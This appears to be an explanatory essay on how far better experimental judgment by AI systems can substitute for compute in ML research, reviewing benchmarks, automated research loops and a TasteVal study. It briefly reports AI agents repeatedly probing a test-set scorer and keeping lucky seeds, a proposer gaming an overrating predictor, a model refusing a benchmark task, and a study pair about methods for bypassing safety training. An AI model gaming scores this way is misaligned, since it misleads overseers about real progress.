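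Fat tails also make predictive validity a worse guide to a test's value. Bing's true effects had a standard deviation of about 0.018%, and a test with 20 million users had a standard error of about 0.022%, so its results correlated at about 0.63 with the true effects. With one million users, the correlation falls to about 0.18. The smaller test still had three quarters of the larger one's value, because most of the value came from a few effects so large that even a noisy test could detect them. If the effects had been normally distributed, it would have had only about a fifth.

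But this only works if big successes also show large effects in the small test. A Bing test with fewer users still measures the outcome the company cares about, but with more random error. A drug that would work very well in people may fail in mice because mice lack the human form of the disease, and testing more mice won't fix that. Small training runs can have the same problem.

The payoffs of machine learning ideas probably have fairly fat tails, since two advances account for most of the progress that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct. This favors trying many ideas. But one of the two, the switch to Transformers, is their clearest example of an advance whose benefit small tests understate.

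Screening ideas before testing them can still help when the value of ideas has a fat-tailed distribution, provided that outstanding ideas pass at a higher rate than others. If screening passes a fifth of all ideas but half of the outstanding ones, each test is 2.5 times as likely to find an outstanding idea. If it passes only a fifth of the outstanding ones too, the team gains nothing and has fewer ideas left to test.

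### How much do researchers differ?

In *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories* (1957), the physicist William Shockley studied publication records at several large laboratories and found that a few people published many times as much as their typical colleagues. He suggested that this happens because a paper requires several abilities whose effects multiply, such as finding a good problem, working on it well, knowing when to stop and writing up the result. Someone 50% better than a colleague at each of eight such abilities would then publish about 25 times as much.

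If Shockley was right, a researcher can publish 25 times as much as a colleague while being only 50% better at choosing problems. Someone who chooses no better than average can also publish a lot by writing quickly, running a large group or having more computers.

Luck adds to the differences, especially when a few ideas produce most of the gains. Suppose many equally skilled teams each test ten ideas from a pool like Bing's, where the top 2% of ideas produce about three quarters of the value. About 18% of the teams will find at least one top idea, and they will look far more skilled than the rest. To measure how well researchers choose experiments, we need to ask them to predict the results beforehand.

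### Predicting which idea will work

People who build products are often wrong about which changes will improve them. *Real-world experiments* quotes a finding by Ronny Kohavi, who ran Microsoft's experimentation group, that only about a third of well-designed experiments meant to improve a key measure did so, even though someone had thought each idea was good enough to build.

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested this skill in machine learning. The task was to compare two competing ideas from a conference paper, such as two methods for getting a model to ignore its safety training, and say without seeing the results which did better on more of the paper's benchmarks. Twenty-five researchers in natural language processing, five for each of five topics, judged 45 pairs between them and took about nine minutes per pair. About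 two thirds had published on their topic.

| Forecaster | Correct, out of 45 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of five experts | 22 | 48.9% |
| Best expert on each topic | 27 | 60.0% |
| Language model trained on past results | 29 | 64.4% |

The experts' majority vote did no better than a coin toss. The best experts seem to have done better, but Wen and colleagues identified them by their scores on these same pairs. With about nine pairs per topic, the best of five people guessing at random would get 69% right on average. The result is therefore not evidence that some experts were better judges than others, although a test this small could easily miss a real difference.

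The experts also had a hard task. They saw only short descriptions, and they judged ideas from published papers, which leave out most of the bad ones. The 45 pairs came from a subset that Wen and colleagues describe as challenging. A researcher choosing among their own half-formed ideas, with time to run a quick check, might do considerably better.

The winning system was a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 that Wen and colleagues trained on 6,000 earlier pairs and gave a tool for finding and summarizing older papers. Its lead of seven pairs over the experts could be partly luck, but it was also right on 77% of the full set of 1,585 pairs, which is too many for luck to affect the result much. Every test pair included at least one idea published after GPT-4.1's training data ended.

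Without the extra training, GPT-4.1 scored about 52% with the same search tool, and other leading models of the time did about as well. Wen and colleagues asked each question twice, with the ideas in opposite orders, and counted an answer as wrong if it changed. A model that guessed at random each time would score only 25% under this rule, so the models without extra training may have been better at the task than their scores suggest, although Wen and colleagues describe them as no better than guessing.

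The trained system might have learned to recognize something other than good ideas, such as which of the two methods was the paper's own. Wen and colleagues checked for many such shortcuts. Accuracy barely depended on whether the newer idea had won, and adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas didn't lead the system to pick them. But accuracy fell to about 61% on pairs where the losing idea was more complex or specialized, and they say they can't rule out other shortcuts.

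Unpublished ideas provide a better check. Wen and colleagues used 33 of them, each paired with a standard method. Human researchers had spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each idea. The system was right on 21 of the 33 (63.6%), and random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time.

That accuracy corresponds to a correlation of about 0.41 between predicted and true quality. If the accuracy is real, a team that proposes ten ideas per run and tests the one with the best prediction would have a compute multiplier of about 4.5 in the model of random ideas. With the 77% accuracy on published pairs, the multiplier would be nearly nine, close to the maximum of ten. But these figures assume that ideas are normally distributed and that the system can also rank the very best ones, and the test included too few outstanding ideas to show whether it can.

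In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), small models trained on past results predicted the success of research ideas at least as well as leading general-purpose models. However, the study covers only language processing and doesn't measure how much a research team would gain by using such a model to choose which ideas to test.

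## Do automated research loops gain more from selection or from more runs?

An automated research loop can show how much good predictions help, because a program can repeat the same search with and without them. In 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published a minimal loop called autoresearch. A language model edits the training code for a separate, small model, runs the code for a fixed time and checks the small model's score. If the score improves, the loop keeps the edit and builds on it. Otherwise, it restores the old code and tries another edit.

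In an automated research loop, a researcher can separately change how long the loop runs and how it picks the next edit, while keeping the language model, the training code and the measure of success the same.

### Picking one proposal out of five

Ji and Ding (2026), in *Rehearse*, compared four versions of Karpathy's loop on nanochat, his code for training a small language model. All four versions used the same language model to generate ideas. They ran five searches per version, each with 100 runs of 30 minutes, and scored each run by the trained model's loss in bits per byte of text.

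| Version | How it chose each run | Average improvement after 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loop | Proposed one edit and ran it | 7.1% |
| Propose many | Proposed five edits and ran the first | 6.9% |
| Select | Proposed five and ran the one it predicted would do best | 8.4% |
| Rehearse | Did the same, with the results of similar past edits in view | 10.7% |

To select an edit, the language model compares every pair of proposals twice, swapping their order the second time, and a proposal gets a vote only if it wins both times. Five proposals require 20 comparisons. Rehearse also looks up earlier edits with similar descriptions and adds one line for each that gives the change and whether it worked.

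Extra proposals did not help until the loop chose among them. Selection added 1.5 points and using past results added another 2.3, with an advantage in all five searches. Selection mostly sped up the early part of the search, while past results helped more later.

After 30 runs, Rehearse had improved the score by 8.9%, compared with 3.3% for the ordinary loop. Rehearse's gain was already larger than the ordinary loop's gain after 100 runs, so the compute multiplier was at least 3.3. The performance multiplier at the end was 1.5. Much of the early lead came from one edit that Rehearse found sooner, a smaller batch size, which was the largest improvement in any of these searches.

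The multipliers were smaller on two tasks with no such dominant edit, image classification on CIFAR-10 and time-series forecasting on ETTh1, both standard datasets. Rehearse matched the ordinary loop's final result after 54 runs on CIFAR-10 and 63 on ETTh1, which gives multipliers of 1.9 and 1.6. It finished ahead in nine of ten searches. In the exception, the ordinary loop reduced the forecasting error by 59.9%, compared with 31% to 45% in its other four searches, so a single search is weak evidence of which method is better.

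Ji and Ding also report how much each version gained in its last 50 runs, which lets us compare selection with doubling the number of runs.

| Average improvement | Ordinary, 50 runs | Ordinary, 100 runs | Rehearse, 50 runs | Rehearse, 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 accuracy | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% | 2.9% |
| ETTh1 error | 36.0% | 40.1% | 36.3% | 54.0% |

On CIFAR-10, switching to Rehearse at 50 runs helped about as much as doubling the number of runs. On ETTh1, it made almost no difference at 50 runs, but the next 50 runs reduced the error by 17.7 points with Rehearse and 4.1 without it. Better selection made additional runs more useful on both tasks.

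The multiplier was also larger for harder targets, as in the model of random ideas. Even if the ordinary loop had kept up the pace of its last 50 runs, it would have needed roughly 225 runs on CIFAR-10 and 270 on ETTh1 to match Rehearse's result after 100. On nanochat, selection and extra runs acted more like substitutes. The last 70 runs added 3.8 points to the ordinary loop's improvement but only 1.8 to Rehearse's, because Rehearse had already found the biggest gain.

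These figures exclude the compute used to propose and compare edits, which could matter for a 30-minute run. Ji and Ding also used a different language model for each task, so the differences between tasks may partly reflect the models. They tested selection without past results only on nanochat, so we don't know how much selection and past results each contributed on the other two tasks.

### Why later choices are harder

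Improvements become rarer and smaller as a search goes on. Ji and Ding examined the logs of AutoSOTA, an automated system that tries to improve the code behind published papers. In its first two iterations, 70% of its edits helped, by an average of 3.6%. From the sixth iteration on, 43% helped, by an average of 0.3%.

Predictions also got worse as the search went on. Ji and Ding took 366 pairs of edits from these logs and asked three language models which edit in each pair did better. They counted an answer only if it stayed the same when they swapped the order of the two edits. Early in a search, the models were right 82.8% of the time. After three or more successful edits, their accuracy fell to 56.9%, even though they gave consistent answers more often. Giving the models information about earlier edits restored most of the lost accuracy.

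| What the models saw about earlier edits | Accuracy late in the search |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 56.9% |
| The full history | 70.8% |
| A language model's reflections on past attempts | 74.1% |
| A summary of the history | 80.9% |
| Only similar edits and whether they worked | 83.5% |

The full history contains everything in the last row, yet accuracy was almost 13 points lower with it, so irrelevant records evidently reduce accuracy. Accuracy also fell, to 80.6%, when the similar edits came with the recorded reason for each failure.

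A simple rule of avoiding anything that resembled a past failure did no better than chance, with 11 correct answers out of 23 late in the search. A failed edit often resembles a good one. In one search, lowering the weight decay hyperparameter from 0.2 to 0.15 made the model worse, but raising it to 0.35 in three steps improved it at each step. A loop that stopped changing weight decay after the first failure would have missed all three gains.

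Ji and Ding calculated how much this accuracy would help a loop that picks one of five proposals. If two of the five would work, a random pick succeeds 40% of the time. A model would succeed about 80% of the time without being given past results, and about 85% with them. Doubling the share of successful runs would be consistent with a compute multiplier of around two. However, the calculation assumes the model's errors in different comparisons are independent, and it uses accuracy averaged over the whole search.

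### Planning in place of runs

Yu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMESCIENTIST*, counted the resources spent on choosing experiments. They gave their system, PrimeScientist, and an ordinary autoresearch loop the same total number of tokens for planning and carrying out attempts. PrimeScientist keeps a tree of research plans. One agent reads the results of past attempts and proposes up to three new plans at a time, and another writes the code and runs the experiments.

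A selection rule decides which branch of the tree to work on. The system chooses each branch it has already tried with probability proportional to Q^α, where Q is the branch's average reward so far. The exponent α is 1/r, capped at 10, where r is the share of the budget left. If two branches have average rewards of 0.6 and 0.5, the system picks the better one 55% of the time at the start, when α is 1, and 86% of the time with a tenth of the budget left, when α is 10. The system therefore explores while it still has time to use what it learns, then concentrates on what has worked.

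Yu and colleagues compared PrimeScientist with autoresearch by running three searches with each system on each of six programming tasks, such as speeding up an image blur or a database operation. Both systems earned an average reward of 0.436, but PrimeScientist made 24% fewer attempts per search (21.6, compared with 28.4 for autoresearch). That is a multiplier of 1.3 if we count attempts.

PrimeScientist got the same reward from the same number of tokens, using 38% of them for planning and making fewer attempts. This tradeoff would be worthwhile if each attempt included a long training run, but these six tasks involved no model training, and the budget did not count GPU-hours.

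Even the multiplier of 1.3 is uncertain, because autoresearch might have reached nearly the same reward if it had stopped after 21.6 attempts. To check this, Yu and colleagues compared the systems at equal numbers of attempts, but they report results only for the three tasks on which PrimeScientist did better, by 1% to 6%. Planning also needs a large enough token budget. On a task about speeding up a database, PrimeScientist scored 0.42 and autoresearch 0.52 with 250,000 tokens, but with a million tokens PrimeScientist scored 0.57 and autoresearch 0.54.

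Four other tasks came from MLE-bench, a collection of past machine learning competitions, and did involve training models. Each system did better on two of them. PrimeScientist made 11 to 15 scored attempts per task, and autoresearch made 21 to 25. PrimeScientist had a clearer lead on twelve tasks that involved rediscovering published findings in AI research, where it averaged 0.774 to autoresearch's 0.702 with half as many attempts. But about two thirds of that lead came from a single task, and each system ran only one search per task.

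The selection rule itself made a modest difference. When Yu and colleagues replaced it with random choice and kept everything else the same, the average reward on six tasks fell from 0.537 to 0.502. The rule therefore multiplied average reward by about 1.07, though this estimate comes from only two or three searches per task.

### Does spending more help?

*Grow a Research World for AI-Scientists* (Lu, Konan and Liu, 2026) found almost no relation between the compute an AI system used and how well it did. The researchers built Scientist World, a set of 1,000 tasks in which an AI system tries to beat the method in a published paper. They tested models from seven companies on ten of the tasks that need less compute, and let each attempt use up to 30 GPU-hours. The systems beat the published method in 84% of attempts when they started from its code and in 74% when they had to invent a method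 from scratch.

GPU-hours explained almost none of the variation in scores, and any trend was slightly negative. Lu and colleagues conclude that better methods, rather than more compute, lead to better results.

The second half of that conclusion doesn't follow, because the systems chose how much compute to use. Suppose each one stops once its result is good enough. One starts with a good idea and gets a good result after 5 GPU-hours. Another starts with a bad idea and needs 20 GPU-hours to get the same result. Their scores are unrelated to their compute use, although the second would have failed without the extra 15 hours. If systems that do poorly at first run longer and still score lower, the correlation will be negative. The tasks also needed little compute, which may have hidden a benefit that larger experiments would show. To measure the effect of compute, researchers would have to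 run the same system on the same task with randomly assigned compute limits.

As evidence that the quality of the research matters more, Lu and colleagues had a language model rate each attempt on five qualities, including creativity and rigor, without seeing its score. The ratings correlated at 0.89 with the models' scores. Some of this correlation is built in, because one of the five qualities was how far the attempt had moved the measured result.

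In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, do research and write papers on eight machine learning topics, then repeated the test on much faster chips. The average review score didn't improve, going from 4.51 to 4.26 out of ten. Zhang and colleagues blame the agent's experiment design. They judged 41% of all Codex's papers underpowered, for example because the agent tested only one small dataset or used a single random seed. Faster chips couldn't fix this because the agent didn't plan the additional runs it needed.

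### Nine researchers in parallel

The case for volume is stronger when many agents work at once and an automatic score tells them how they are doing. In a 2026 project at Anthropic, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine agents an open problem in AI safety: how to train a strong model when the only labels come from a weaker one. The problem resembles that of people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. The score is the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

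score = (method − weak model) / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak model)

If the weak model is right 60% of the time and the strong model would reach 80% with correct labels, a method that reaches 75% scores 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. The nine agents, all running Claude Opus 4.6, reached 0.97 within five days. Together the agents worked for 800 hours, which cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. At the $119 an hour that TasteVal assumes for an expert, $18,000 would pay for about 150 hours of human work.

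This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of volume. The researchers tuned existing methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. The agents could also submit as many answers as they liked to the program that scored them on the test data. Some agents tried many random seeds, kept the luckiest model and used it to train the next one. More runs give a search like this more chances to find a lucky score, as well as a better method.

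The best method also worked on separate math and coding datasets, so its success was not all luck. Another of the agents' methods worked on math but failed on coding. The team also tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, but the half-point gain was within the noise.

Giving each of the nine agents a different broad research direction also helped. In one run with directions, the agents improved much faster and finished with a higher score than in one run without them. The agents without directions soon converged on a few approaches, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. Experiments chosen separately for a batch also tend to be too similar.

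More detailed guidance led to worse results. When the team had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, the agents progressed much more slowly because they had committed to ideas that sounded good, many of which didn't work. Agents also did worse with a fixed workflow. Without one, they tended to test an idea's main assumption with a quick, small experiment before committing to full training. So even this argument for running more experiments relies on a good deal of selection, both by the people who chose the directions and by the agents themselves. Wen, Qiu and colleagues call it "debatable whether we need taste or just diversity" in choosing directions.

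ASI-ARCH, a 2025 project in which an AI system ran nearly 2,000 experiments on new neural network architectures, led its developers to conclude more broadly that the number of discoveries grows with the compute spent on the search. But the count would grow this way even if the system learned nothing between runs. If 5% of random ideas beat a fixed baseline, 1,000 runs will produce about 50 discoveries and 2,000 will produce about 100. In the model of random ideas, however, the best of 2,000 is only about 6% better than the best of 1,000. A steady supply of discoveries therefore doesn't imply steady progress in the best architecture.

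### Variety among ideas

Selection and more runs both help less when the ideas are similar. In the model of random ideas, the best of five independent proposals is on average 1.16 standard deviations better than a typical one. If the five are versions of the same idea and share half of the variation in quality, choosing the best with perfect judgment gains only 0.82 standard deviations, and running all five gains no more than that.

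In *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?*, Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2025) measured how varied agents' initial ideas were, such as the types of model they planned to try, in 11,000 recorded attempts at MLE-bench. More varied ideas went with better results. This could be because better agents have more varied ideas, so in a controlled test, the researchers changed the prompt to make the same agents' ideas less varied. Performance fell, which is good evidence that variety itself helps.

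*FML-bench* (2025), another benchmark of research agents, found a similar pattern among agents that used the same language model. Among different language models in the same agent program, variety mattered less, and skills such as reasoning and coding also played a role.

Better language models may not produce this variety on their own. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, a study of agents that generate ideas together, reports that stronger models produce better individual ideas but add less and less variety. A loop with a stronger model may get a better first proposal but gain less from choosing among five proposals.

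## How much computing can better experimental judgment replace?

An AI system that does well in an automated research loop may be good at choosing experiments, or it may just write code with fewer bugs. TasteVal, a benchmark Jaffe and Sherburn introduced in October 2026, separates these two skills and compares AI systems with human experts on the same tasks and budget. The best system, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much experimental compute as the best expert to reach the same score.

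### Separating judgment from coding

Each TasteVal run has a Researcher and a Coder. The Researcher is the model or person taking the test. It decides which experiments to run, describes each one to the Coder and interprets the results, but it never writes experiment code. The Coder, which is always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on a single H100 and reports back. One monitoring model rejects any description so vague that the Coder would have to make research decisions, and another blocks any report that suggests what to try next.

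The eight tasks include curating training data, training and fine-tuning language models, and making models resist adversarial prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the tasks secret so that no model can train on them, but they describe one they left out of the benchmark. In that task, the Researcher has five billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages and must choose 500 million of them, so that a small model trained on the selection predicts clean text in all nine languages as well as possible. The pool has over a billion tokens of German but only 12 million of Zulu, so the Researcher must decide which pages to drop and how often to repeat the scarce languages.

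A run ends after 40 hours of GPU use or 120 hours in total, whichever comes first. Time spent thinking does not count toward the 40 hours. The Researcher sees its scores on a validation set, but the final result depends on a separate test set.

The 24 experts had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Jaffe and Sherburn paid each to read about the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand and did not let them use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline.

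Splitting the work in two might have held the models back. To check, Jaffe and Sherburn had Opus 4.8 do both jobs itself, and its compute multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 when it worked through the Coder. The single agent made about three times as many training runs in the same GPU time, but this brought no measurable gain. Jaffe and Sherburn didn't run a similar check for the experts, who may lose more than a model does when they can't see the code.

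### Calculating the multiplier

Two runs rarely finish with the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare them at the weaker run's final score. If the expert took 10 hours to reach the score that a model reached after 40, the model's compute multiplier is 10/40, or 0.25. They ran each model six times per task and combined the results with a geometric mean, so multipliers of 4 on one task and 0.25 on another average out to 1.

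This comparison can't distinguish between weak models, because every score below the expert's first submission gives the same multiplier. It also doesn't measure how far a strong model exceeds the expert's final score. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare each model with whichever of three references (GPT-4, the experts or Claude Opus 5.0) is closest to it in release date, then convert the result into expert units. For example, Opus 5.0 has a multiplier of 1.29, so a model twice as efficient would get a multiplier of about 2.6.

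| Researcher | Compute multiplier | 95% interval | Performance multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15–4.37 | 1.14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 0.75–3.70 | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 0.77–3.02 | 1.13 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 | 0.69–2.33 | 1.11 |
| Best expert on each task | 1 | – | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45–1.78 | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.16–0.54 | 0.70 |
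| o1 | 0.07 | 0.03–0.14 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.01–0.08 | 0.22 |

Of these models, only Opus 5.5 has an interval entirely above 1. The intervals are wide mainly because there are few tasks and a model's multipliers often differ by orders of magnitude from task to task. Opus 5.5 refused one task, and multiplying its result on one of the other seven by 100 would nearly double its overall multiplier. Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident in the trend across models than in any single model's multiplier.

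Older models such as o1 usually kept their first working solution and spent the rest of the budget tuning its hyperparameters. Newer ones are more likely to keep finding improvements. After the first 30 GPU-hours, 43% of Fable 5.1's runs still improved their test score, compared with 21% of GPT-5's.

### Why savings accelerated but scores did not

The compute multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14 months until OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Since then, it has doubled every 3.0 months (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0). If that pace continued, some forecasts of AI progress would move earlier. The performance multiplier has doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period (8.4 to 29.8), with no significant acceleration.

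Both trends can hold because scores rise slowly late in a run, so a model that finishes slightly ahead of the expert will have passed the expert's final score much earlier. An average Opus 5.5 run reached that score after about 17 hours (40/2.3) and finished 14% above it after another 23 hours.

The same increase in the compute multiplier raises the performance multiplier less at higher scores. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, the compute multiplier rose about ninefold and the performance multiplier about threefold. Between GPT-5.2 and Opus 5.5, the compute multiplier rose another eightfold, but the performance multiplier rose only 1.6-fold. At the recent rate, doubling the final score takes more than four doublings of the compute multiplier. Four doublings at 3.0 months each take a year, close to the measured doubling time of 14.6 months for the final score.

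The acceleration in the compute multiplier is fairly robust. It appears in at least 82% of resampled datasets under every variation that Jaffe and Sherburn tried, including comparing every model directly with the experts. The steady pace of the performance multiplier is less certain. The most likely point for a change in that pace is also the release of GPT-5.2, but the p-value is 0.12, so the analysis could easily have missed a modest acceleration.

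### When longer thinking pays

Thinking harder between experiments can replace some experimental compute. With low, medium and maximum reasoning effort, Opus 5.0 had compute multipliers of 0.58, 0.97 and 1.29. Jaffe and Sherburn then forced it to think even longer. While an experiment was running, the model had to generate 200,000 tokens before it could sit idle. It began writing down numerical predictions before seeing results, setting conditions for stopping an experiment early, and searching the literature more widely.

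On the six tasks in this comparison, Opus 5.0 was 1.38 times as compute-efficient with the longer thinking as at maximum effort (95% interval 0.86 to 2.18), but a run cost 53% more in total. If costs build up evenly over a run, reaching the same score costs about 11% more (1.53/1.38), because the extra thinking costs more than the GPU time it saves.

That result depends on how cheap the experiments were. Let G be the cost of GPU time for a full run, T the cost of ordinary thinking and coding, E the cost of the extra thinking, and m the compute multiplier that the extra thinking brings. Reaching the same score costs less with extra thinking when:

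(G + T + E) / m < G + T

which is the same as:

E / (G + T) < m − 1

With m at 1.38, the extra thinking must add less than 38% to the cost of a run. An average Opus 5.5 run cost $282, and the Opus 5.0 runs with longer thinking cost 42% more, or about $400. An ordinary Opus 5.0 run must have cost about $262, with $100 for GPU time (G) and $162 for everything else (E), so the extra thinking (T) cost about $139. If each experiment used more chips for the same number of hours, G would grow while T and E stayed the same.

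| H100s per experiment | Ordinary run | Same score with longer thinking | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $262 | $290 | +11% |
| 2 | $362 | $363 | 0% |
| 8 | $962 | $797 | −17% |
| 100 | $10,162 | $7,464 | −27% |

The extra thinking breaks even at about two chips, when GPU time makes up 56% of the ordinary bill. For very large runs, the saving approaches 1 − 1/1.38, or 28%, if the multiplier m stays the same at larger scale, which nobody has tested. The interval for m includes values below 1, at which extra thinking never saves money. At the top of the interval, it would cut the cost of the same score by 30% even on one chip.

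Idle chips can also eliminate the gain. The model did its extra thinking while experiments were running, so it did not leave the GPU idle. If a thousand chips sat idle for an hour while a model thought, the idle time would cost $2,500, 18 times the cost of the extra thinking in a whole run.

The same calculation applies to human judgment. An expert's run cost $9,123 on average, about 32 times as much as an Opus 5.5 run. Almost all of that was salary, so replacing the expert with Opus 5.5 on one chip saves mostly salary. With a thousand chips, the GPU time for a full run would cost $100,000, and a compute multiplier of 2.3 would save about $57,000 of that, far more than the expert's pay.

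### Predicting results before running experiments

Jaffe and Sherburn also tested how well models could predict the results of 1,173 experiments from their main runs. Each model read the task, the proposed experiment, and the earlier experiments in the run with their scores, then predicted the new score. Jaffe and Sherburn divided the prediction error by the average change between consecutive scores earlier in that run. If scores had changed by an average of two points, an error of one point would count as 0.5.

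Always guessing that the score will stay the same gives an average error of 0.61. Even a perfect predictor would have an error of at least 0.21, because repeating an experiment with new random seeds changes the score. The models have closed about half of this gap, and their error is falling by only about 0.05 a year. Compute multipliers have risen much faster, so better score predictions probably explain little of the recent jump.

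Models can be useful for choosing experiments without predicting exact scores. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had models propose 288 changes to programs for eight small machine learning competitions, ran the changed programs, and asked five models to predict the results from the code. Opus 5.5 correctly predicted 82% of the time whether a change would help or hurt, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.70 with the actual changes in score. In the model of random ideas with ten proposals per run, a correlation of 0.70 would give a compute multiplier of about eight.

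The real multiplier would probably be lower, because Bansal and colleagues asked for half of the changes to be harmful, and spotting those is easier than ranking ten ideas that are all meant to help. Every model also underestimated large changes in the score. When a change improved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 typically predicted an improvement of about 1.2. This doesn't affect which idea ranks first, but it could lead a team to reject an expensive run that would have been worthwhile.

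Records of past experiments, which also helped Ji and Ding's loop, improve predictions more than extra reasoning does. For *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 2,653 experiments that had used about 172,000 GPU-hours. They asked language models, with and without records of past experiments, to rank changes that those records did not include. On changes to a small language model, raising Claude Opus 5 from low to maximum reasoning effort improved the rank correlation from 0.61 to 0.65. Giving it the records at low effort raised the correlation to 0.89. The weakest of 13 models did better with the records than the strongest did without them.

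Wang and colleagues then simulated a team that could run only three of every 16 proposed changes to that small model. With three random choices, the best change the team ran was on average 0.0132 bits per byte worse than the best of all 16. With Opus 5's choices, this gap fell to 0.0028 without records and 0.0007 with them. Three runs chosen by Opus 5 did nearly as well as all 16, with about one-fifth as many runs. But the 320 records took 320 runs to produce, and each round of selection avoids only 13, so a team that made those runs just for this purpose would need about 25 rounds to recover the compute. A team that keeps the results of its ordinary research already has the records. Records from other models also helped, reducing the average gap by about half.

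The savings were smaller in a complete research agent. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) had an agent write 15 candidate programs at each step, while a language model chose one to run by comparing their plans and code with earlier results. Across 20 tasks, each run for 24 hours on one GPU, this raised the average score from 0.684 to 0.711. The agent reached its previous 24-hour score in 14.9 hours, a compute multiplier of 1.6. This multiplier excludes the time spent choosing programs, about 40 minutes per 24-hour run.

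Foster and colleagues also let the chooser run five-minute pilot experiments. The final score rose to 0.729, but the pilots came out of the same GPU budget, so reaching the old score took 15.5 hours. Longer pilots would have helped little, since in a separate test of choosing the better of two programs, accuracy rose only from 78.5% with five minutes to 84.0% with four hours.

Better choices could not have raised the final score much further. When Foster and colleagues ran all 15 candidates at each step, kept the one with the best validation score and counted only that candidate's running time, the agent scored 0.748, only 9% above the agent with no help in choosing. A team that wants a larger gain has to generate better candidates or look further ahead than the next score.

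### When predictions take the place of runs

Most of these systems predict results to decide what to run next. MLE-World, a small language model (Ko, Wang and colleagues, 2026), also replaces some runs. It reads a program and predicts everything the program would print, including error messages and the final score, and a research agent uses this prediction to revise the program. The agent actually runs a program when the model's confidence is low or when the model predicts a new best score.

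The confidence threshold for accepting a prediction depends on the predicted outcome. A program that crashes usually does so within seconds, so the agent can run many of the programs it expects to crash and get the exact error message. A program that works may train for hours, so the agent accepts a prediction of success more readily. This is a sensible way to divide a computing budget, because it reserves real runs for cases where they are short or where a mistake would matter most.

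MLE-World's predicted output matched the real output for 77.9% of 1,700 new programs, compared with 41.1% for the best general-purpose model tested. Agents guided by MLE-World scored up to 22.1% higher on average while spending less time on real runs. But MLE-World was trained on about 497,000 executed programs for the same 17 tasks. A new research problem has no such archive, so this result is weak evidence of how well MLE-World would predict unfamiliar experiments.

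Predictions can also go wrong when a system trains to score well on them. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a language model learned to propose changes to other models' training, and its reward was the improvement a second model predicted. Testing every proposal in this kind of training would take 25,600 runs of about 45 GPU-hours each and cost more than $16 million. But when the predictor relied on a fixed set of past results, its rankings eventually became worse than random, as training favored proposals it overrated.

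Lin and colleagues largely prevented this by periodically running the proposals with the highest predicted gains and adding the real results to the predictor's records. On new tasks, the trained model's proposals then improved standard language models by more than twice as much on average as proposals from OpenAI's GPT-6-sol. Even so, 39% of the trained model's proposals made the target model worse. An organization that selects experiments by prediction therefore has to keep testing the ones its predictor ranks highest, since overestimates are concentrated among them.

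### Noise, new methods and hidden scores

The experts were better than the models at judging whether a result was real. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts used their first experiment to measure how much the score varied between repeated runs, and later ignored any smaller improvement. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a new random seed. Repeats matter because the best of 20 changes that have no effect will still score about 1.9 standard deviations above average by luck. A Researcher that keeps such a change may waste runs trying to build on it.

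Experts also canceled more experiments partway through, an average of 5.4 per run, compared with 1.6 for Opus 5.5 and 0.6 for Fable 5.1. One reason for the gap between experts and Fable 5.1 is that Fable 5.1 put several training runs into each experiment, while experts usually tested one change at a time. Opus 5.0 canceled 3.4 experiments per run when it had to think longer, up from 1.3 at its ordinary maximum effort.

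TasteVal probably understates how much poor handling of noise would harm research, because Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks whose scores vary little. A model that relies on single runs can do well on these tasks but still draw wrong conclusions in research where the noise is as large as the improvements.

No model invented a new method. Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Fable 5.0 compare 540 final submissions with the published literature, and it found none with a new essential component. The weaker runs mostly tuned standard recipes, while most of the stronger ones combined several published methods. A search of about 1,600 experiments from the best runs, including failed experiments, also found no new methods.

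But the experts didn't invent a new method either. Of their submissions, 20% tuned a known recipe, 72% combined known methods, and 8% changed the structure of a known method. Forty GPU-hours may be too little for a new method to produce gains, so the test can't show whether experts are better at inventing one. The measured savings came from using existing methods more efficiently, so they may not carry over to research where progress depends on finding something like the Transformer.

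The savings also depend on having a clear score to aim at. For four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn made versions that hid the scoring rule and gave the Researcher no validation data or scores. Opus 5.0's compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. Both models almost always built their own tests, though Opus 4.5 usually took them from its training data. The tests often predicted the real score poorly.

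With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The multipliers also compare models working without validation scores to experts who had them. Experts would presumably have done worse without the scores too, so the models' disadvantage would be smaller if both worked without them.

### From one chip to a research program

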